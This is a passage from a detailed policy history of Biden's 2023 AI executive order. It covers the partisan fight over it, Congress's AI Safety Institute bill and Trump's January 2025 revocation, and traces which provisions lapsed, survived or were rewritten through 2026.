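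Within days of the signing, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined other technology investors and AI researchers in a letter warning Biden that the order could harm open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that reporting duties would burden small companies more than large ones with big legal departments. Few small companies could have reached the general reporting threshold in 2023, but the argument was stronger for later years, because training was getting cheaper and more of them might reach it.

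### The dispute over RAND and effective altruism

RAND's part in drafting the order became controversial in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. The grantmaker had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of them regard a future AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems.

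VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* described further connections. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and a senior scientist there, Jeff Alstott, had worked together in the Biden White House before they joined RAND in 2022. Politico called both men well-known effective altruists. Matheny also sat on a trust that could choose some of the directors of Anthropic, one of the companies the reporting duties were meant to cover.

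The timing of one grant looked bad for RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He divided it among several projects, including a policy training program, a center for research on China and a fund for research to inform policymakers. The gift shows that the donors were supporting an institution that advised the government on the subject they cared about, but none of these purposes shows that they paid for particular provisions of the order.

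Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND center on biological and technological risks, replied in VentureBeat that RAND had advised policymakers for decades and that Politico had made ordinary work sound like a conspiracy. He said effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone experienced in the field had probably met some of them. He also said that neither he nor his center had helped draft the order or known about it, and that the provisions on protecting model weights were already in the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023.

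Nevo's last point is correct, but it covers only one provision, and he could speak only for his own center. His point also does not address the critics' complaint that experts from one movement had too much influence over what the government treated as a danger.

People outside the right made that complaint too. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* linked the order to a movement that it accused of promoting stories of AI doom. Other critics told reporters that worry about extinction drew attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. They thought the government was paying too little attention to the subjects of the equity provisions, which was almost the opposite of the conservative complaint.

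Some writers on the right combined the two agendas. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, a researcher linked to effective altruism, as head of AI safety at AISI. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) accused effective altruists of bringing together "a coalition of leftist issues groups" to take control of AI. It stressed that Moskovitz had spent more than $50 million on electing Biden, and blamed the coalition for what it called the far-left politics of Gemini, Google's AI model. In February 2024, Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it drew historical figures as the wrong race.

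The evidence for this alliance was thin. The article noted that a Google paper cited the Biden order in discussing the company's work on responsible AI, but the order contained no instructions on what Gemini should draw. Civil rights groups and AI safety researchers had pressed for different provisions and often competed for attention. Still, the argument gave conservatives a partisan reason to distrust the catastrophic-risk measures themselves. Even an order confined to those measures would have been open to attack over RAND, over Christiano and over Moskovitz's donations to Democrats.

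### The attorneys general and the House hearing, February and March 2024

In early February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in response to a NIST request for comments on its work under the order. All 20 were Republicans, according to State AG Report. Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, led the group, which included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Virginia. They argued that the Defense Production Act let the president order the production of goods for defense but not supervise the development of a new technology.

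They added an argument about speech to this legal argument. In passages quoted by Fox News, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and pressing them to suit the administration. They also told NIST not to use its assignment to "push a partisan agenda of censorship", and warned that the process would entrench large technology companies. Their claim about a pretext was a prediction, and they had no example of an official using a test report for this purpose. But it explains why the censorship objection extended even to the narrow reporting duty. A developer's test results would show officials a model's answers, and an official who disliked those answers might press the company to change them.

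The attorneys general also said that they shared the goal of safe and trustworthy AI and wanted a bipartisan solution. Conservative readers may have got a different impression from RedState's article about the letter, *Republican Attorneys General Rip Biden Executive Order to Promote 'Equity'* (2024), which put equity in the headline although much of the letter's argument concerned the Defense Production Act, innovation and censorship. The headline is a small but clear example of partisan coding, because it took its label from a part of the order that was not the letter's main subject.

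Mace's second hearing, held on 21 March 2024, was more hostile than her first. She titled it *White House Overreach on AI*, and its transcript (House Oversight Committee, 2024) is the most detailed record of the Republican case against the order. Mace called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She pointed out that the country was not at war and that the new powers had no natural end, because AI would not go away.

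Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of new technology, gave three legal arguments:

- The act addresses threats to the ability of American industry to supply what defense needs, and the United States already led the world in AI.
- The reporting duties would not increase production, since all that companies would produce for the government was sensitive documents.
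- The president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 bills on AI.

These arguments are mainly about the act as a production law, with little about its separate power to demand information. The Commerce Department had used the act for decades to make companies answer surveys about their industries, though requiring regular safety reports on individual models was new. When Representative Tim Burchett asked whether any president had used the act to extract information from companies, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another market-oriented group, said he did not know of a case.

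The issue also came up at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on the act. Luke Nicastro of the Congressional Research Service said the AI order raised a question about where Congress thought these powers were appropriate, but he did not say that Biden had broken the law. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, publicized the exchange.

Mace's witnesses argued that the order could hinder innovation. Chilson said companies might keep their models below the reporting threshold to avoid the paperwork. Thierer argued that the order would hold back American companies while China and the Gulf states remained free to build what they liked. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought developers would feel they had to ask permission first. The order only required developers to report their own tests, though Huddleston also said it made them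 submit to red-teaming run by the government.

Mace raised a related worry about security. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before, and the Commerce Department would now be collecting secrets about the most advanced AI systems, an obvious target for foreign spies. Better protection of the data could have met this practical objection, at least in part, without giving up the reports.

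On censorship, Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, "even those concerning politics or religion". She reminded the witnesses that former intelligence officials had wrongly suggested that the Hunter Biden laptop story was Russian disinformation. Thierer and Chilson feared that the government would misuse the results, and Chilson thought people might become afraid to use AI to say things officials disliked. The order's text gave these concerns slight support, since its interim list of test subjects included influence on "real or virtual events", which could be read as covering political persuasion.

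The equity provisions got much less attention from Mace's witnesses. Thierer devoted part of one paragraph to them, warning that the order's language on algorithmic discrimination could lead to a new regulatory regime. Democrats focused on equity. Representative Ayanna Pressley praised the order for protecting civil rights and contrasted it with Trump's record on surveillance and immigration. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' only witness, applauded Biden for including words such as "equity".

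Turner Lee also defended the order's breadth, saying that the drafters had intended what might look like "a variety of issues packaged into one". She reminded Republicans several times that the Defense Production Act applied only to certain parts of the order and that the rest covered areas such as the workforce, research and consumer protection. Mace herself was glad that the order strengthened the government's AI workforce and its ability to buy AI services.

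Chilson said that the order could have focused on protecting civil rights from government misuse of AI, and that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act undermined Pressley's goals in that area. In his view, the safety measures were hurting the civil rights measures, the reverse of the usual argument about bundling. This was one libertarian's opinion, and other conservatives disliked the equity provisions far more. But his objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans would have accepted the reporting duties if Biden had left civil rights out.

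Breadth did hurt the order in another way, by making it look like legislation. Chilson called it the longest regulatory executive order in American history, 88 times as long as the median order, with 136 required products such as reports and guidance documents. He suggested it was so long partly because many people had asked for different things. Representative William Timmons asked who had written it. When Turner Lee replied that the American people had, through years of public consultation, Timmons answered that most of them would have no idea what the 10^26 threshold meant. A shorter order on frontier models would have raised the same legal question about the Defense Production Act, but it would have looked less like an act of Congress.

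### The Republican platform and Trump's allies in Silicon Valley

In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted Trump's promise in its new platform, which pledged to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", saying it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development, MeriTalk reported. The same passage also said that "Republicans support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing" (Shepardson 2025, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*).

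In these two sentences the party objected to the burden on innovation and to left-wing content, and it hinted at censorship by mentioning free speech. It left out the objection that the order misused emergency powers, which McMorris Rodgers, Mace and the attorneys general had put near the center of their case. A technical dispute about the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, would have been out of place in a short campaign document. Leaving it out also kept a future Republican president free to use the act.

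The party did not specify which ideas were left-wing or which provisions held back innovation, and it did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, the reporting duties or AISI. The platform therefore does not show whether Republicans wanted to end federal testing of frontier models or had not considered it. Because the platform condemned the order as a whole, a president who wanted to carry out the pledge had no reason to treat its provisions separately.

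The same month, Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, announced on their podcast that they would support Trump. Their "Little Tech Agenda", published in early July, had argued that regulation was hurting startups and protecting large companies. AI was only one of their reasons for supporting Trump. They also objected to Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and to a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains. Their arguments belonged to the innovation category, and an order limited to catastrophic risk would not have satisfied them, because the reporting duties were among their objections.

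Also in July, The Washington Post reported that Trump's allies were drafting a replacement order with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The draft called for an immediate review of burdensome regulations and "Manhattan Projects" to develop military AI. It also proposed "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Some of the people planning Trump's AI policy therefore wanted to keep some form of model evaluation, led by companies, although the platform had not mentioned it.

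### The vote on the AI Safety Institute, July 2024

Congress could have protected AISI from the next president by writing it into law. On 18 April 2024 Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to do this, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Its nine sponsors included four Republicans, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds. Rounds's support was consistent with his earlier request that regulators wait for Congress.

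The bill told AISI to develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and it provided for testing facilities with the national laboratories. It left out the reporting duties and did not use the Defense Production Act. It had sponsors from both parties, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and many other technology companies endorsed it. The bill was close to what someone would propose to save the least controversial part of the safety agenda.

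Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the AISI bill anyway. The committee had already pulled it from a planned session in May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. Before the next session, Cruz filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, including one that would have replaced the whole AISI bill, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported.

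Cruz explained his position on 31 July in a Senate Commerce Committee opening statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that wealthy AI companies exaggerated the dangers of their own products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the result. The rules would protect those companies from smaller competitors, a process known as regulatory capture. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical". He also dismissed catastrophic risk and social policy concerns together, mocking the idea of a bureaucracy that would stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, speeding up climate change and wiping out humanity.

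The support of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft fitted Cruz's account, but large companies can support a measure because it is useful, not only because it hurts competitors. A voluntary testing institute is also a weak barrier to new companies. Cruz did not oppose every rule on AI. He promoted his own bill against fake sexual images, the Take It Down Act, as a narrow solution to a real problem.

The committee then voted on the AISI bill and its amendments. Cruz lost on several proposals that would have weakened the Biden order, according to MeriTalk, but Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reports that several of his other amendments passed. One instructed the president to issue a directive barring federal agencies from taking actions or issuing rules or guidance that called for AI systems to be "designed in an equitable way", among other things.

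As amended, the bill would have made AISI permanent and forbidden agencies to pursue an important part of the Biden order's equity agenda. Read literally, the amendment might even have affected NIST's own risk framework, which covers harmful bias. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the amended bill passed by voice vote, so there is no list of who voted for it. Democrats had a majority on the committee and let the bill go forward with the amendment. They may have hoped to remove the amendment later, or they may have been willing to accept it to make AISI permanent.

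Supporters of the two agendas reacted differently. IT Brew (2024) reported that critics thought Cruz was trying to undo the protections in Biden's order, and quoted one who said that the amendment "doesn't just destroy the bill". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, commended the committee the same day for passing this bill and three others, in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). The Federalist had attacked the center in April for proposing emergency powers over AI. The center's reaction suggests that some safety advocates were ready to accept a bill that opposed equity rules, although a statement issued so quickly may not have reflected every amendment.

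Republicans were divided too. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office presented the AISI bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI (*Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*, 2024). Sen. John Thune welcomed the Commerce Committee's approval of his bill with Klobuchar (*Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Three months before the election, and after the party had promised to repeal the Biden order, Republican senators were still sponsoring AI safety legislation, so at least for them, opposing the order did not mean opposing everything in it.

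In September 2024 the Republican-led House Science Committee approved a similar bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would have set up a center at NIST for AI "advancement and reliability", a name without the word "safety". Neither bill got a floor vote. Time was short after the summer, and although DLA Piper had suggested adding AISI to the annual defense bill, Congress did not do so. The Senate bill went no further than being placed on the calendar on 18 December, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended in January, and AISI still had no law of its own.

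### Cruz's letter after the election

Two weeks after Trump won the election, Cruz extended his criticism from the order to the wider field of AI safety. In a letter of 21 November, he asked the attorney general for documents about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group that was holding a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent because it had commented on American policy and its staff had met policymakers in Washington.

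Cruz wrote that some academics believed AI posed "risks" to "safety", which they defined as disinformation, bias and environmental risks. His main source was an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report did discuss those subjects, but it also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, which Cruz left out of his list. He also said that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", citing its references to unemployment and inequality, but the conference he was complaining about dealt with companies' plans for handling severe risks from frontier models.

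In the letter, Cruz combined objections about innovation, left-wing content and censorship. He warned that European-style rules would put the United States behind China and that the "radical left" would use them to control speech. Under his definition of AI safety, even research on catastrophic risk counted as part of a left-wing program. The Biden administration had helped make that reading possible when Harris argued that AI safety must cover everything from biased algorithms to threats to humanity. But Cruz could portray AI safety this way only by leaving out the risks of weapons and loss of control.

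## January 2025: the revocation and what it ended

By 19 January 2025, Biden's last full day as president, federal agencies had done most of the work the order required. In October 2024 the White House counted more than 100 completed actions, mainly reports, guidance and appointments within the government. But the Commerce Department had not finished either of the two rules that would have put lasting duties on private companies.

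### What existed on 19 January 2025

| Measure | Stage | What it rested on apart from the Biden order |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Complete and operating | The Commerce Department's own authority |
| AISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Complete and in use | The companies' consent |
| Information requests to developers | One survey complete, regular reports only proposed | The Defense Production Act |
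| Reporting rule for developers and cluster owners | Proposed in September 2024 | The Defense Production Act |
| Rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024 | Emergency powers and Trump's order of January 2021 |
| Budget office memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Complete, but agencies had only begun to apply them | Laws of 2020 and 2022 on government AI |
| NIST guidance | Partly complete, partly in draft | NIST's general role in technical standards |
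| Framework for screening DNA orders | Complete, with grant conditions due to start in April 2025 | Agencies' control over their own grants |

AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024, gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, AISI and its British counterpart had tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies took part voluntarily, and AISI could not stop a release.

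The budget office's first memorandum, from March 2024, covered agencies' use of AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum safeguards to systems that affected people's rights or safety or, with some exceptions, to stop using those systems. The second memorandum, from September 2024, covered purchasing and applied only to contracts that agencies advertised from late March 2025, after Biden had left office.

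NIST had published final guidance on the risks of generative AI and on secure software development. AISI's guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which was closer to the catastrophic risks the order addressed, was not yet final. AISI released a second draft for public comment a few days before the inauguration.

### The reporting rule and the 10^26 threshold

Developers had to give the government only the reports that the Commerce Department requested. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defense industries, first requested reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024).

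That proposal, published on 11 September 2024, would have replaced the single survey with regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

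BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared it equally, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. BIS also proposed to count only clusters with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

Critics had argued that the Defense Production Act was about producing goods, and BIS partly answered them. It wrote that makers of military equipment, sensors and cybersecurity software would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. By this argument, the rule was an ordinary survey of an industry that defense depends on. The argument was weaker for tests of whether a model could help someone make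 a biological weapon. BIS justified those tests by the need to prepare defense companies for enemies who use AI, which has less to do with production.

The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and BIS did not publish a final rule before Biden left office.

No public record shows that any company reported a training run above 10^26 operations. When BIS made its proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also wrote that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". But survey answers are confidential, so a company could have reported such a run without the public knowing.

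The duty also covered planned and ongoing training, and at least one run of that size probably began before the revocation. xAI released its model Grok 3 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated that training it took several times 10^26 operations. Under the order's wording, the Commerce Department should have required a report on that run. The department has not disclosed whether it did.

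### Order 14148: one item among 78

Trump revoked the Biden order within hours of taking office, in Executive Order 14148. According to his follow-up order of March 2025, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Order 14148 cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda.

Trump gave three reasons for the revocations in Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs had corrupted American institutions, that orders to "open the borders" had endangered the public, and that "climate extremism" had driven up inflation and overburdened businesses with regulation. None of these reasons concerns AI. The words "artificial intelligence" appear only once in Order 14148, in the title of the Biden order.

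The complaint about DEI comes closest to applying to the AI order, which had equity provisions. In the same list, Trump revoked Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity, which the AI order had cited in its principles. The complaint about regulation resembles what Republicans had said about AI, but Trump was referring to climate policy.

The list runs roughly by date, so the AI order comes between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Seventeen of the items dated from Biden's last three weeks in office, and several of these only settled who would run a department if its leaders left. Because the document covers so many subjects, readers cannot tell from it how closely Trump's advisers had examined the separate parts of the AI order. The document left in place Biden's order on AI data centers, which he had signed six days before the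 revocation.

Order 14148 told the heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review the work that agencies had done under the 78 orders and memoranda, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. It did not automatically cancel that work. Its only immediate instruction to agency heads was to end the "implementation of unlawful and radical DEI ideology".

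### Order 14179: a review and an action plan

On 23 January, Trump signed Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. Many accounts wrongly credit this order with revoking Biden's. The White House made this mistake itself in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which lists revoking the Biden order among the things that "today's executive order" did. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies (2026) makes the same mistake. It also wrongly dates the order to 20 January and treats everything done under the Biden order as revoked.

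Trump revoked the Biden order three days before he issued *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which therefore refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The opening section of the new order states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section names one, and the order has no clause that cancels anything.

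Order 14179 started a review of everything that agencies had done under the Biden order. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had to identify any action that conflicted with or hindered a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If they could not make a change immediately, they had to grant every available exemption until they could, so a company could get relief from a requirement before the agency formally repealed it.

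This review overlapped with the one in Order 14148, but technology and security advisers led it instead of domestic and economic advisers. The order required them to begin immediately but set no deadline. The same advisers had 180 days, until 22 July, to write an AI action plan, and the budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that the order did not name the policies that were holding AI back. David Sacks, the investor Trump had chosen as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was equally general at the signing. He said the aim was to make America "the world capital in artificial intelligence" (Axios, 2025).

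The fact sheet was much harsher than the order. In the order, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and mentioned barriers to innovation, but he did not say what he thought was wrong with Biden's policy. In the fact sheet, the White House called the Biden order "dangerous" and said it put "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies that developed and deployed AI. This was an exaggeration, at least for companies that only deployed AI.

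The fact sheet also adapted the Republican platform's sentence about the Biden order, replacing "Radical Leftwing ideas" with "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It moved the complaint about ideology to a separate sentence on bias and social agendas. The White House kept both objections but made regulation the main reason for the repeal, at least in its publicity.

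Neither the order nor the fact sheet mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or AISI. The White House did not reject all federal guidance on AI, and it praised Trump's first administration for issuing "the world's first AI regulatory guidance" for the private sector.

### What lapsed and what survived

After the revocation, agencies no longer had to complete unfinished tasks under Biden's order or follow its eight principles, and the White House AI Council lost its basis. The commerce secretary no longer had to require reports from developers or update the compute thresholds. Companies had already answered the 2024 survey, and no final rule required them to send anything more. The reporting duty, which Republicans had attacked for over a year, therefore ended without a court ruling or a formal repeal procedure.

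The Commerce Department kept its power to ask for the same information. BIS had based the survey on Defense Production Act powers that the president delegated to the department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, which Trump left in place. His officials could have sent developers another survey immediately, but they no longer had a presidential instruction to do so.

AISI and its testing agreements survived because neither depended legally on the Biden order. The Trump administration could still change the institute's work, and in June 2025 it gave the institute a new name and focus.

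The budget office's memoranda also stayed in force until new ones replaced them that spring. NIST's published guidance remained available and was still voluntary for companies. The DNA screening framework remained in place after the revocation, although its requirement for federally funded researchers had not yet taken effect.

Guidance from other departments, such as that on tenant screening and hiring, was easier to undo than a final rule because a department can usually withdraw guidance without public notice and comment. The civil rights laws behind the guidance still applied.

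The two rules were only proposals, so they needed no repeal. On his first day, Trump also told agencies not to issue new rules until his appointees had reviewed them. The reporting rule nevertheless remained among the Commerce Department's active projects. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows it at the final rule stage in the spring 2025 agenda, months after Trump had revoked the order it was based on.

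Some officials may have wanted to keep the reporting rule, or perhaps nobody had removed it from the spring agenda. Agencies often carry old text forward. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 still cites a Biden order on regulatory review that Trump had revoked along with the AI order. But the officials who prepared the spring agenda labeled Biden's chip export rule "Rescinding" and did not label the reporting rule that way.

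The department's main plans for 2026 do not include the reporting rule. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not mention it in a July 2026 summary of pending, completed and withdrawn rules, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The department probably let the proposal drop without announcing a decision.

The rule on cloud customers had firmer legal support, because it also carried out an order Trump signed in January 2021. In November 2026 the Trump administration addressed part of the same problem through export controls. A rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Biden's proposal covered customers from every foreign country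 but mainly required cloud providers to identify them and report on their training runs.

### Biden's other AI orders and rules

Trump treated some of Biden's AI policies differently from others. The table includes Biden's order on digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as a non-AI comparison.

| Instrument | Main purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital assets order, March 2022 | Study the risks of digital assets and a possible digital dollar | Revoked on 23 January 2025 |
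| Outbound investment order, August 2023 | Restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology | Kept, and Congress put a similar program into law in December 2025 |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Guide military and intelligence uses of AI | Placed under review on 20 January 2025, but not revoked then |
| Data center order, 14 January 2025 | Offer federal land for AI data centers and clean power | Revoked on 23 July 2025 |
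| Chip diffusion rule, 15 January 2025 | License exports of advanced AI chips and model weights | Unenforced from May 2025, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity order, 16 January 2025 | Improve software security and use AI for cyber defense | Amended in June 2025, with parts kept |

The outbound investment order used the method most similar to the AI order's, because it also relied on compute thresholds. Under the Treasury Department's final rule, Americans generally could not invest in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the AI order required American developers to report. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025, so it was binding when Trump took office. It restricted investors in Chinese companies and put no duty on American AI developers.

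Order 14148 gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including the one on AI, and recommend which ones to rescind. The AI memorandum had made AISI the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, so one presidential instruction to test them remained in effect after the Biden order was revoked, at least during the review.

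The data center order lasted six months. Trump revoked it in Order 14318, according to the U.S. Code. Trump's replacement order was also meant to speed up data center construction, but it dropped Biden's emphasis on clean power. Trump changed the cybersecurity order less. He removed its provisions on digital identity documents and narrowed the part on AI, but kept measures to share data for research on cyber defense.

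The chip diffusion rule was much harder to remove than an executive order. The Commerce Department published it five days before the inauguration, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so companies never had to follow its main requirements.

A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also found that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The department disagreed and called the announcement an early step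 in a longer process.

The department had difficulty replacing the rule. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) found in its midyear review that the old rule had still not been repealed.

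Gayed (2026) reported in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the formal repeal came in November. The repeal was apparently part of the same BIS rule that restricted remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule restored earlier license requirements and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Trump administration had taken 18 months to replace a rule it had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and the new export controls were stricter in some ways.

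The digital assets order had no such protection. Like the AI order, it covered many subjects, including consumer protection, financial stability, crime and climate. Trump revoked it on the day he signed Order 14179, in a separate order that also barred agencies from creating a digital dollar. He had now revoked two of Biden's broad technology orders within four days, though only one of them dealt with catastrophic risks from AI.

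## February to December 2025: which parts were kept, rewritten or dropped

Trump's January orders left agencies' existing AI work in place until his officials had reviewed it. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto predicted that most finished documents would survive. He thought AISI would continue, though probably under a name that stressed innovation and American leadership. He was less hopeful about the budget office's rules for government AI, because the new administration disliked terms such as "rights-impacting". He was right about AISI, but the budget office kept more of its rules than he seems to have expected.

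### Vance's speech and NIST's change of vocabulary

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full account of the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and to make sure it benefited workers.

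Vance also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. Cruz had made the same argument against the AISI bill in July 2024. Vance conceded that some safety concerns would remain, but he did not say what would happen to AISI. Reuters reported that AISI staff had not joined the American delegation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

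Three days later, Britain's center-left Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government may have wanted to please Washington, but its decision showed that American conservatives were not the only ones separating security from questions of bias.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to members of AISI's research consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted members to offer. It had also cut a passage encouraging work on discrimination and another on tools for tracing the origin of AI-made content. It now asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

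An agreement with outside partners is limited evidence of what AISI's own staff were doing. But it shows that in early 2025 officials grouped "safety" and "fairness" together as unwelcome terms, much as Cruz had in his letter after the election. They did not yet distinguish catastrophic risk from equity, at least in public.

### The April memoranda on government AI

On 3 April the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both of Biden's memoranda on government AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) covers agencies' use of AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025) covers purchasing. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in a White House announcement (2025) that agencies had fallen behind "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement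 processes".

The budget office could not simply cancel the rules on use, because a 2020 law required it to issue a memorandum on the subject. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, kept much of the structure of the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Biden memorandum of March 2024. Both versions apply to AI whose output is a principal basis for an important decision or action, and both require agencies to stop using a system that does not comply. The details differ:

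| Subject | Biden memorandum, March 2024 | Trump memorandum, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with a list of 14 presumed uses for each | "High-impact" AI, with one list of 15 presumed uses |
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real ones | Required, reflecting expected real-world results |
| Impact assessment | Required, with special attention to underserved communities | Required, covering privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and costs |
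| Independent review | Required | Required |
| Bias | Agencies had to test for significant differences between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | No test for group differences, but agencies must watch for possible violations of civil rights law |
| Notice | Agencies had to tell people about the use of AI and about adverse decisions involving it | No separate duty |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
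| Opting out | Required where practicable | Only for pilot programs, when possible |
| Public consultation | Agencies had to consult affected communities | Agencies must let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Allowed, with published summaries | Allowed on the same grounds, plus an exemption for small, short pilots |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

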